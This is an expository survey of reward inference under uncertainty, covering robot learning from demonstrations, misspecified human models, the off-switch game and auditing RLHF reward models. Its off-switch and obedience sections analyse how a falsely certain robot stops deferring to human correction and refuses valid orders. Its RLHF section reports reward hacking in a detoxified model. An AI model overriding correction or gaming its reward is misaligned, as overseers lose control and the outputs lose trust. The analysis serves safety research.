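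The edited belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, a difficulty that also appeared in simulation.

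Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of a separate group who had corrected the robot by moving its arm. Comparisons were much less physically demanding than corrections (3.8 against 31.7). The difference in overall workload (17.4 against 24.2) was not significant.

The method depends on correctly sorting features into well-taught and poorly taught groups. The user study did not test this sorting, because the researchers gave the robot the true groups. In simulation, the robot sometimes classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught. It then discarded good information and scored lower until the comparisons had replaced it. After this mistake the robot has to ask more questions, but its uncertainty remains visible.

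The opposite mistake, classing a poorly taught feature as well taught, is more dangerous because the robot keeps its false confidence and has little reason to ask. Its explanations make this worse by directing the person's attention to other features, and the model then treats the person's answers as uninformative about the neglected one. If the language model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the robot ends up confident that the feature's weight is near zero. The instructions make this error more likely by telling the language model to label a feature irrelevant whenever its importance is unclear.

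### What the reward model can express

Weighted sums of a few features keep the calculations manageable, but they may leave out the true reward. A neural network can represent many more rewards, though it has far too many parameters for a full posterior. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep track of uncertainty in only 200 directions. Their networks have more than 4,000 parameters, θ, which they write as

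θ = Az + θ\*

Here θ\* is a network trained on a small initial set of comparisons, z is a list of 200 numbers, and the fixed matrix A converts them into changes to the network. The method represents beliefs about z with a normal distribution. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, updates this distribution after each answer without reprocessing earlier answers.

On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the method predicted the choices of simulated people at least as well as four alternatives. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of networks. On the one task where Zhou and Biyik checked calibration, its confidence in its predictions was closest to how often they were right. The simulated people followed the assumed formula, however, and none of the methods did well with labels from a crowd of real people who disagreed with each other.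 A method can also predict the answers to typical comparisons well while being wrong about the reward in unusual situations. The belief has no uncertainty outside the 200 directions, and it has a single peak, so it cannot represent two very different explanations of the same answers.

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, measured how much the choice of reward model matters. They simulated assistive-device users whose preferences depended on eight outcomes in complicated ways. When the reward model was a weighted sum, the learner's error in predicting preferences levelled off above 10%, however many questions it asked. With a Gaussian process, which can represent curved relationships, the error kept falling.

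Other ways of choosing questions sometimes did better than EIG in these tests. The learner did not know in advance what outcome a device setting would produce, so it could not be sure of producing the comparison it had chosen. To reach 10% error, it needed 958 random questions, 563 chosen by EIG, or 413 chosen by a new score that also counts how much a question would reveal about the device. With the largest number of outcomes, EIG needed more questions than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that EIG favored questions in regions with almost no data, where the candidate rewards differ only because they extrapolate differently. Even 413 questions would take about 14 hours at two minutes each, although about 50 were enough when the test left out the closest choices.

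Park and Collins also gave the learner the wrong list of outcomes. Extra outcomes that did not affect the person's preferences made it slightly less accurate, while missing outcomes sharply increased its error. They therefore advise keeping any feature that has a moderate chance of mattering. By that standard, a robot like the one in the coffee study should ask about an unclear feature.

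## Confident and wrong: errors in the model of the person

Suppose a flower bed lies across the muddy route at fork B. The person has c = 9, so without the flowers they would cross the mud rather than take the detour, which costs 12. But they value the flowers at 10, which raises the cost of crossing to 19, so they take the detour 99.9% of the time. The robot watching them has a model that doesn't include the flower bed. It considers only three possible costs of mud, 1, 9 and 20, and initially treats them as equally likely.

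After the robot sees the person take one detour at B, it gives c = 20 a probability of 95%, and after a second, 99.8%. The entropy of its posterior falls from 1.58 bits to 0.27 and then to 0.02. A better sampler would not help, because this posterior is exact, and the robot also has the right β. The error is that it attributes the detours to a dislike of mud, when the person took them because they like flowers. A later fork, D, has the same mud but no flowers, and its detour costs 15. The robot will take that detour. The 95% value-at-risk (VaR) of that choice is 0 after the first observation, but its true regret is 6.

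### Certain of the least bad candidate

Collecting more demonstrations at B makes the error worse. Each choice multiplies the odds between two candidate rewards by the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to that choice. Over n independent choices, the logarithm of the odds of r₁ against r₂ therefore grows on average by

n × [D(r₂) − D(r₁)]

Here D(r) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour that r predicts. It is the average of log(true probability / predicted probability) over the person's choices, and it is zero only if the prediction is exactly right. If r₁ has the smaller divergence, its odds grow exponentially, even if both divergences are large. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that when a model does not contain the truth, the posterior settles on the candidates with the smallest divergence.

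The candidate that best fits a person's choices can still fit them very badly. Suppose the person hardly minds mud (c = 1) but values the flowers at 11. Crossing and the detour both cost 12, so they choose each half the time. Under the robot's model, a person with c = 9 takes the detour 5% of the time, and a person with c = 20 takes it almost always. After ten choices, five of each kind, the odds of c = 9 against c = 20 are about 44 billion to 1, and the true value, c = 1, is even less probable than c = 20.

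Yet a person with c = 9 and no flowers to spare would take five or more detours in ten visits only about one time in 20,000. The posterior compares the candidates only with each other, so it doesn't show that all three fit badly. Comparing the record with the predictions for c = 9 would expose the problem. In the first example, the same check would find nothing wrong, because c = 20 predicts the detours almost perfectly.

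### The options a person had

A robot also has to make an assumption about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy design made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

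The same thing can happen at fork A, where the detour costs only 4. Suppose a person with c = 20 misses the sign for the detour and crosses the mud. The robot assumes that the person saw the detour and rejected it, so it gives c = 1 a probability of 99.3%. If it had known that the person saw only one route, it would have learned nothing about c from the crossing.

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) analyses a person who always picks the best option they have. A robot that overestimates this person's options can become completely certain of the wrong reward. A robot that underestimates those options keeps at least as many candidate rewards as it should, and at worst learns nothing. In the paper's example, someone steers a robot arm with a joystick and cannot help spilling most of a cup of coffee. If the robot believes the person could have carried the cup upright, it concludes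 that they wanted to spill the coffee.

Their remedy is to compare the demonstration with alternatives that the person could certainly have produced. The robot generates these by adding small errors to the person's movements, using fewer joystick commands, or holding the commands steady. Most of these alternatives spill more coffee, so by comparison the person seems to have been trying to keep the cup upright. Ten students taught a robot arm three tasks that they could not demonstrate properly. The method recovered the students' reward weights more accurately than standard Bayesian IRL, and they rated it higher.

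Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error in grids with lava and a goal, with 24 simulated cases of each. They measured regret against the policy the robot would have learned from the correct set of options, so regret is negative when an error happens to produce a better policy.

| Options the robot assumes | Who has the best option | Effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
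| Some of the person's options are missing | Both | Usually too high | 0.04 |
| Some extra options | Both | Usually too low | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Both | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| Some extra options | Only the robot's list | Usually too low | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some extra | Only the robot's list | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, and sometimes the error is harmless on average. Suppose the person would pick the same option from either set, and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. Each harmful mistake is then matched by an equally likely one that helps by the same amount, so the expected regret is exactly zero, although an individual robot may still have one of the harmful versions.

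Regret reached 24.7 in one case in the last row. The person's choice can then be the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. In one grid, it concluded that a person trying to avoid lava preferred long paths through it.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options, while Jonnavittula and Losey suggest assuming too few. One reason for the difference is that Jonnavittula and Losey's proof covers only people who choose perfectly. If people make mistakes, overlooking an option can also produce false confidence. Suppose there are no flowers at B, but there is a bridge that costs 8, and the person takes the detour anyway. The detour is a mistake whether c is 9 or 20, so it is weak evidence about the mud, and the correct probability of c = 20 is 58%. A robot that does not know about the bridge would calculate 95%.

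Which options the robot's list contains therefore matters more than how many. In the coffee example and the last row of the table, the list includes better options that the person did not have. It can also leave out worse options that the person avoided.

### Carelessness and bias

A robot that overestimates β treats slips as preferences. If the person at B has β = 0.1, the robot should assign only 51% probability to c = 20 after one detour, but if it assumes β = 1, it assigns 95%. A robot that assumes too low a β stays uncertain for longer than it needs to.

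Whether the error changes what the robot does depends on how the robot uses the reward. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that in a series of unrelated choices, a wrong β makes no difference to a robot that acts on the single best-fitting reward, because it only rescales that reward. A robot that acts on the posterior mean can choose differently, because β determines how much weight the data get relative to the prior.

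Boltzmann mistakes are random, but people also make systematic mistakes. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and loss aversion in random environments with 64 possible rewards. It measured a robot's inferences by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward. If all 64 rewards are equally likely, the log loss is ln 64, or 4.16. A robot that assumed a biased person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 could have a higher log loss than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior.

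In one grid example, a person who plans only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because the other is more than four steps away. If a robot assumes the person considered both rewards, it infers that the distant one cannot be much larger than the nearby one.

In many of the simulations, a robot that knew only the type of bias, not its strength, still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann mistakes. A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and their behaviour removed only 0.3% of the robot's uncertainty. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes overtook by leaving the road, depending on how much they valued speed, and their behaviour removed half of the uncertainty. The robot gains this extra information only if it knows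 how far ahead the driver plans.

### Doing and showing

People may also behave differently because they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 59 people to walk to one of three goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others, the teachers, for helping a partner work out which goal it was. The teachers took the path that best distinguished their goal on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the non-teachers. In a second experiment, teachers wandered over several colours of safe tile, or looped back and forth, to show that the tiles were safe. A standard IRL algorithm learned more from the teachers than from the non-teachers.

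This suggests that a robot should allow for teaching, but doing so is risky. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. A person who does not mind walking on grass, and is just going somewhere, takes the pavement half the time. A teacher who does not mind would always take the grass, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes that the person is just going somewhere, it gives "keep off the grass" a probability of 67%. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it gives 100%, and it is wrong whenever the person was an ordinary pedestrian who did not mind walking on grass.

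Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is never the better of the two. Let U be the payoff that the person and the robot share, such as the accuracy of what the robot learns. Then

U(teacher, robot expecting a teacher) ≥ U(teacher, face-value robot) ≥ U(doer, face-value robot) ≥ U(doer, robot expecting a teacher)

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best possible match for the person it expects. The middle step holds because a teacher adapts to a face-value learner and does at least as well with it as someone who is not teaching.

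They then tested both robots on data from 60 people in the coloured-tile task. Even when people were trying to teach, the face-value robot was slightly more accurate, although the difference was not significant. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected a teacher fell to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance.

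A more accurate model of behaviour does not necessarily solve this problem. Milli and Dragan construct a case in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, but gives the true rewards a lower joint probability, 0.125 compared with 0.148. (The paper misprints the second figure as an expression equal to 0.099, which would reverse the conclusion.) The first model is better at predicting actions that already identified the reward, but worse at interpreting ambiguous ones. Showing that a model predicts people well therefore does not show that a robot can safely use it to infer rewards.

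### Several people, several motives and repeated choices

Five crossings and five detours at B could also come from a household in which one person has c = 1 and another has c = 20. A robot that treats them as one person again becomes certain that c = 9, although neither person has that value.

One person can have conflicting motives too. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models someone who judges an automated decision rule by several priorities at once, such as saving as many people as possible and saving their own family. When these priorities conflict, a question with only two answers hides the conflict, and the person may answer arbitrarily. Standard models treat such answers as noise around a single scale of value.

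Some priorities do not show up in these comparisons. Someone who wants a rule to spread harm fairly between groups cannot judge one case without knowing what the rule does in the others. Flanigan and Si show that the data can reveal nothing about such a priority, even to a learner that knows it might exist. For the conflicts that do show up, their simulations suggest that letting people report indecision can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. They studied comparisons, but a demonstration is also a forced choice, since a person at a fork has to go one way or the other.

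A robot can also count one decision several times, because the usual formula treats every recorded choice as a fresh decision. About one in 21 people with c = 9 would take the detour by mistake on a first visit to B. If such a person then repeats the route out of habit on the next two days, the robot multiplies the odds of c = 20 against c = 9 by about 21 three times and reaches about 9,400 to 1, although the single real decision justifies only about 21 to 1. Giving each record a third of its usual weight would correct this, but it is rarely clear how many separate decisions a recording contains.

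### Using a poor fit as a warning

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed a remedy for missing features. The robot does not fix β in advance. It updates a joint belief about the reward and β:

b′(r, β) ∝ P(behaviour | r, β) × b(r, β)

If no reward explains the behaviour, the model fits best by treating the person as acting almost at random, so the estimate of β is close to 0. At β = 0, every reward predicts the same behaviour, so the belief about the reward stays at the prior. The robot can therefore stop and ask for help when β is low for every candidate reward. Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the reward weights, since larger weights would otherwise have the same effect as a larger β.

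Suppose the robot at B gives β = 0 and β = 1 equal prior probability. Five crossings and five detours are about 5,000 times as probable under random choice (β = 0) as under the best alternative, c = 9 with β = 1. The probability of β = 1 falls to about 1 in 16,000, and the probability of each cost of mud stays at one third, so the false odds of 44 billion to 1 disappear. But the method does not help when the person always takes the detour, because the wrong reward then fits the choices perfectly. After ten detours, the robot assigns a probability of 99.7% to β = 1 and 99.8% to c = 20.

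In a study by Bobu and colleagues, 12 participants guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When participants were avoiding the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right reward with a high β. When they were keeping the cup away from their own bodies, which the model did not include, β was low and the robot's belief about the reward stayed spread out.

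The researchers then changed the starting position, so that some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from these paths, with a high β, that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants went close to the laptop, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered β again. The method therefore needs demonstrations that separate the missing feature from those in the model.

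An error in the model of the person can also raise a false alarm. Participants who were asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the ideal motion under the model was to drop to the table at once. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor fit, although all 12 together led to the right reward.

A faster version handles corrections, in which the person pushes the arm while it moves. It estimates β by comparing the force of the push with the smallest force that would have had the same effect on the features in the model. A sideways push that lowers the arm a little is an inefficient way to ask for a lower arm, so the robot learns little from it. In a study with another 12 people, this version had significantly lower regret than a fixed β when the model lacked the relevant feature, and did no worse when the model included it. Participants noticed less unwanted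 learning but did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task. A low β only stops the robot from learning something false, and someone still has to add the missing feature.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a bias

If the model of the person is wrong, it seems natural to learn that model from behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this cannot work without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns the reward into a policy π:

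p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. A person who avoids the mud at every fork might dislike mud and choose well, or love mud and always choose the worst option. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every environment, so changing the environment, as Amin and Singh proposed for people who act optimally, cannot distinguish them. Whatever policy a machine adopts, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

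A preference for simple explanations does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner's goal adds almost nothing to that length. Some useless explanations are even shorter than the sensible one, such as a reward of zero with a planner that follows π whatever the reward is. This argument is less formal than the rest because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

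Some assumption about how people's choices relate to their welfare has to come from outside the data. The Boltzmann formula contains one, because it limits β to zero or more, which rules out the mud-lover who always chooses badly. Simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that a rough assumption can be enough if it specifies the right type of bias.

Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions on how far a person's real behaviour may depart from the model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. Their results cover models that assume the person is optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and close variants of these. The conditions apply to any algorithm that uses the same model of the person.

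Even a tiny departure from the Boltzmann model can make the robot confident in the wrong reward. Suppose a person with c = 20 daydreams once in 150 visits to fork A and walks through the mud. Their behaviour differs from the Boltzmann prediction by less than one percentage point, but after 149 detours and one crossing, the robot favours c = 9 over c = 20 by more than 20,000 to 1. This does no harm at A, where the detour is right either way, but at a fork B with no flowers, the robot would cross mud that the person hates.

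### Questions that confirm the mistake

A robot that chooses its own questions may not find such errors any sooner, because it ranks the questions with the same faulty model. After two detours at B, beside the flower bed, the robot is 99.8% sure that c = 20. A demonstration at fork D, where there are no flowers, would expose the mistake, because the person would cross the mud there 99.8% of the time. The robot calculates an EIG of 0.016 bits for asking at D and 0.020 bits for asking again at B. It therefore asks at B, sees another detour and becomes more certain. With a stopping threshold of 0.1 bits, it would not ask at all.

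When all the candidate rewards share an error, they give the same wrong prediction of what the person will do. Expected information gain (EIG) is low in these cases, so a method that picks questions by EIG will tend not to ask about them. Asking some random or deliberately varied questions is slightly less efficient but can reveal such errors. Bobu and colleagues also call for research on how to ask for varied input.

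Varied questions only partly solve the problem. If the person crossed at D twice, the robot would switch to giving c = 9 a probability of 98%. It would then plan to walk through the flower bed at B. No single cost of mud is right at both forks, so the robot needs a model that includes the flowers.

### Why a certain robot resists correction

People can often stop a robot that is making a mistake, provided that it lets them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when it would. The robot has an action in mind, whose value to the person, U, it does not know for sure. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait, so that the person can switch it off. Waiting is better than the best alternative by

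Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. If the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either above or below zero. The robot gains from waiting because the person's decision is evidence about U. As the robot's uncertainty shrinks to nothing, so does Δ. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only with a person who never makes a mistake.

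Suppose the robot announces at fork D that it will take the detour, and the person can send it through the mud instead, deciding by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Compared with the mud, the detour is worth 5 if c = 20 and −6 if c = 9. If the robot considers the two values of c equally likely, Δ is 2.48, and it waits for the person's decision. Δ falls to 0.24 after the robot has seen one detour beside the flower bed, and to −0.02 after the second, when the robot expects to do slightly better by ignoring the person. In fact the person has c = 9 and would almost certainly have stopped it, so the robot loses 6 by ignoring them.

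Overriding a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. A robot with false certainty treats a competent adult the same way, because it attributes the adult's objection to a mistake. The off-switch game describes only the robot's incentives, and engineers can also build an off switch that the robot cannot disable.

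Milli and colleagues study a robot that receives a series of orders, learns about the reward from them, and decides each time whether to obey. If its model is correct and it acts on the posterior mean, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, because it can correct for the person's mistakes. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a robot with the wrong list of features. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less often than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the list contained unnecessary features, the robot obeyed more often than with the correct list, and it still eventually reached the full advantage. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

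A missing feature can make a robot refuse an order no matter how often the person repeats it. If the flowers at B were worth 20 to a person with c = 9, crossing would cost 29, and the person might reasonably order a detour that costs 25. But crossing costs at most 20 under every reward in the robot's model, so the order always looks like a mistake to the robot.

Such refusals can also serve as a warning. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that acts on the best-fitting reward will obey its first order whenever some reward in its model makes that order the best choice. They had the robot obey its first ten orders and check whether it would have obeyed each one if it had received no others. If it would often have refused, its model probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well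 when none were. The check relies on a property of the best-fitting reward, and Milli and colleagues do not know of a similarly simple one for a robot that acts on the full posterior.

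## Reward uncertainty in language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model's scores can be uncertain for all the reasons described so far. Its mistakes are also easy to exploit, because training searches a vast number of possible answers for ones with high scores. Researchers call finding bad answers that score well reward hacking.

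A developer needs to know how far to trust a reward model during training, while an auditor has to infer from a finished model's text what reward its developer used.

### A model's answers as demonstrations

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the state and the answer as the action. The task ends after one action, so the Q-value equals the reward and there is no planning problem to solve.

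The link between reward and behaviour is familiar. RLHF usually penalises a model for moving away from the model it started as. If τ is the strength of the penalty and π₀ is the starting model, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ)

This is the Boltzmann formula with 1/τ in place of β, except that answers the starting model already favoured keep an advantage. Suppose an auditor takes one answer to a prompt from each model and shuffles them. Bayes' rule gives the probability that answer a came from the fine-tuned model and b from the starting model. The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

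P(a came from the fine-tuned model) = σ((r(a) − r(b)) / τ), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

An auditor can recover the developer's reward, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt, by fitting a reward that distinguishes the two models' answers. This assumes that training reached the best policy and that the auditor's reward model is flexible enough.

The formula is the same as for human comparisons, but the auditor's label always favours the fine-tuned model's answer, even when it is worse, whereas a person may prefer either answer. If fine-tuning also happened to make answers shorter, the inferred reward will favour short answers. Human and auditor labels both concern only differences between answers to the same prompt. Cai, Yuan and colleagues criticise preference-based methods for modelling these differences instead of the reward of each demonstration (*Approximated Variational Bayesian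 Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*).

### Auditing a detoxified model

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tested this kind of inference on models whose reward they knew. They fine-tuned small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the text. Their method has five steps:

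1. For each prompt, collect a continuation of about 20 tokens from the starting model and another from the fine-tuned one.
2. Turn each text into a list of features by averaging the language model's internal states, and standardise the features. They stay fixed from then on.
3. Model the reward as a weighted sum of the features, with a normal prior centred on zero for the weights.
4. Use variational inference to fit a factorised normal posterior, which has a mean and a variance for each weight but no correlations.
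5. Split the pairs into five equal rounds, and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

With features from Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the inferred reward ranked 75.2% of the pairs correctly. It gave a randomly chosen toxic text a worse score than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the figures were 77.3% and 92%. On a second task, where the hidden reward was for helpfulness, both models ranked about 73% of the pairs correctly.

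Bou and colleagues also report good calibration. The smaller model's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of about 0.04 for pairs and 0.09 for single texts. But they first applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the scores to make the probabilities match the frequencies, so part of this agreement comes from the scaling.

The reported Brier score of 0.053 is also inconsistent with the accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. A prediction that favours the wrong answer gives the right one a probability of at most 0.5, which contributes at least 0.25. If 24.8% of the predictions are wrong, the score must therefore be at least 0.062. The reported score must compare the predictions with something other than these labels, or use rescaled predictions that sometimes favour a different answer.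 These tests evaluate predictions about text, so they do not measure interval coverage for the reward weights.

The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which Bou and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model again, this time on the posterior mean of the reward from each round. The first-round reward led to reward hacking, with the model avoiding toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds 2 to 5, the model wrote fluent text on the right topic, and toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier.

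The later rewards were clearly better for training, but each round added data and another 3,000 optimisation steps, and either could explain the improvement. Training used only the posterior mean, so its success does not show that the width of the posterior was right.

### Why the posterior had to shrink

Bou and colleagues treat the shrinking posterior as direct evidence that the data are resolving the ambiguity between rewards, and expansion as a sign of conflicting, uninformative pairs. We can check this interpretation by calculating how one comparison changes the width of the posterior.

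Let Δφ be the difference between the two texts' features, θ the weights, and α a fixed scale. The predicted advantage of the fine-tuned model's text is m = α θ·Δφ, and the probability that the label favours that text is p = σ(m).

| | Label favours the fine-tuned text | Label favours the other text |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | log σ(m) | log σ(−m) |
| Slope with respect to m | 1 − p | −p |
| Curvature with respect to m | −p(1 − p) | −p(1 − p) |

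The slope moves the posterior mean, and the curvature determines how much the posterior narrows. Reversing the label changes the slope but not the curvature, so at a given reward, contradictory labels narrow the posterior exactly as much as consistent ones.

For a factorised normal posterior, setting the derivative of the variational objective to zero gives the new variance v′ of a weight in terms of its old variance v:

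1/v′ = 1/v + α² × Σ (Δφ)² × E[p(1 − p)]

Here Δφ is the difference in that weight's own feature, the sum runs over the comparisons in the round, and E is an average over the fitted posterior. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so no variance can rise from one round to the next. Even random labels would shrink the posterior. The posterior can expand, which would be a warning sign, only if the optimiser stops early.

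Contradictory labels can produce a narrower posterior than labels that agree. Suppose a model has one weight with a prior variance of 1, and the data are 100 comparisons between texts whose features differ by 1, with α = 1. If the labels split evenly, the most probable weight is 0 and p is ½. Each comparison adds ¼ to the prior's inverse variance of 1, for a total of 26, so the standard deviation is about 0.20. If all 100 labels agree, the most probable weight is 3.36 and p is 0.97. The inverse variance is 4.2, so the standard deviation is 0.49.

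This reasoning is correct within the model, because an even split is good evidence that the feature makes no difference on average. But the labels would also split evenly if the feature was good in half the prompts and bad in the other half. The posterior would then narrow around a weight of zero, which is wrong for every prompt.

A proof in *Learning from Failures* has a similar weakness. Each pair constrains θ·Δφ to be at least 0, and the method raises this minimum to M for pairs that the current reward misjudges or nearly ties. Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter requirement leaves a smaller set of rewards. However, any reward that strictly prefers the right text can meet it once multiplied by a large enough number. Apart from rewards with exact ties, the requirement removes only scaled-down copies of rewards that remain in the set. The proof therefore does not explain why, in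 their experiments, the method recovered rewards that reduced toxicity more effectively than those from standard IRL.

### From −196 to −897

Bou and colleagues measure the width of the posterior by the log-determinant of its covariance, which for a factorised posterior is the sum of the natural logarithms of the variances. In an appendix, they report that on Llama-3.2-1B the log-determinant was −196 with a single round and −897 with five, while accuracy on pairs hardly changed (76.0% and 75.2%). They conclude that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability".

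These totals are easier to interpret as averages. Dividing the log-determinant by the number of weights and taking the exponential gives the geometric mean of the variances. There should be one weight for each number in the model's internal state. That state has 2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task and model | Log-determinant | Number of weights | Average variance |
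|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 1B, one round | −196 | 2,048 | 0.91 |
| Toxicity, 1B, five rounds | −897 | 2,048 | 0.65 |
| Toxicity, 8B | −1,285 | 4,096 | 0.73 |
| Helpfulness, 1B | −778 | 2,048 | 0.68 |
| Helpfulness, 8B | −1,184 | 4,096 | 0.75 |

Interpreting these averages requires the prior variance, which the description of the experiments gives only as σ². If it was 1, the average weight kept about 65% of its prior variance after five rounds and its standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.80, so much of the ambiguity remained. The average could also hide large differences between weights. For example, the log-determinant would be −897 if the data had cut the variance of about 195 weights to 1% of the prior and left the other 1,853 unchanged. The average after five rounds is 29% lower than after one, whatever the prior variance was.

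The table also shows that the 8B model has a higher average variance than the smaller model on both tasks, which contradicts Bou and colleagues' claim that rewards become more identifiable as models grow. They cite the 8B model's lower log-determinant as evidence, but that log-determinant is a sum over twice as many weights.

If the calculation is exact, splitting the data into rounds cannot explain the drop from −196 to −897. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of every comparison, and grouping these factors differently does not change their product. It is unclear from the appendix whether the single round used all the pairs or only a fifth of them. The drop comes from the computation if the round used all the pairs, but if it used a fifth, the two values are based on different amounts of data.

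If the prior variance was 1 and the variance of every weight shrank equally, the size of the drop implies that the single round added 0.10 to each weight's inverse variance and the five rounds added 0.55 in total. Each of the five rounds therefore narrowed the posterior about as much as the single round did. This could happen if the single round used a fifth of the pairs, or if the code gave each fifth the weight of the full dataset. The single-round fit may also not have finished, since it had 3,000 optimisation steps and the five rounds had 15,000 in total.

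Splitting the comparisons into rounds can also narrow an approximate posterior by itself. Processing the 100 comparisons that all agree in five rounds of 20, with a normal approximation to the posterior after each round, gives a final standard deviation of 0.38 instead of 0.49. In the early rounds the estimated weight is small, so p is closer to ½ and each comparison narrows the posterior more. Later rounds don't undo this narrowing, even when the estimate has moved to a value where the same comparisons would narrow it less.

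Over the five rounds, the reward's score for ranking single texts by toxicity rose from 0.795 to 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is evidence that the reward improved somewhat, because the score uses labels from outside the posterior. The mutual information between a text's label and the weights, which is the same as expected information gain, fell by almost half. However, it is calculated from the posterior, so it falls when the posterior narrows for any reason.

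### Features that always occur together

A factorised posterior can also shrink in directions that the data don't constrain. Suppose one feature measures swearing and another measures insults, and in every pair of texts the difference in swearing equals the difference in insults. The comparisons then constrain only the sum of the two weights, not how it is divided between them.

Suppose both weights have a prior variance of 1, and the data add 99 to the inverse variance of each. The factorised posterior gives each weight a variance of 0.01, so their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. In the exact posterior, each weight has a variance of about 0.50, and the difference still has its prior standard deviation of 1.41. The factorised posterior therefore shrinks the standard deviation of the difference tenfold, although no comparison could provide information about that difference. This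 error would matter for a text that contains swearing without insults.

Internal states of language models have many correlated features, so the problem is probably not rare. If there are fewer comparisons than weights, some changes to the weights don't affect any comparison. The earlier check with potential shaping also works here, using any change to the weights that leaves every prediction the same.

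### Variance as distance

Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. They take this as confirmation that the method recognises unfamiliar inputs. Much of the correlation follows from the linear model. If v_j is the posterior variance of weight j, the variance of the reward for a text with features φ_j is

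Var(R) = Σ v_j φ_j²

The features are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the training data. The paper uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations from the average text and corrects for correlations between features. Without that correction, the squared distance is Σ φ_j². If all the v_j are equal, the variance is a multiple of the squared distance, and the correlation between the two is exactly 1. This is already true under the prior, before the method uses any data.

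With independent, normally distributed features, the correlation would fall to 0.989 if the variances v_j varied by about 15% around their mean. The correction for correlated features could lower it further, so the result was not guaranteed. But random labels would have produced about the same correlation, which makes it poor evidence that the method has learned where its reward is wrong.

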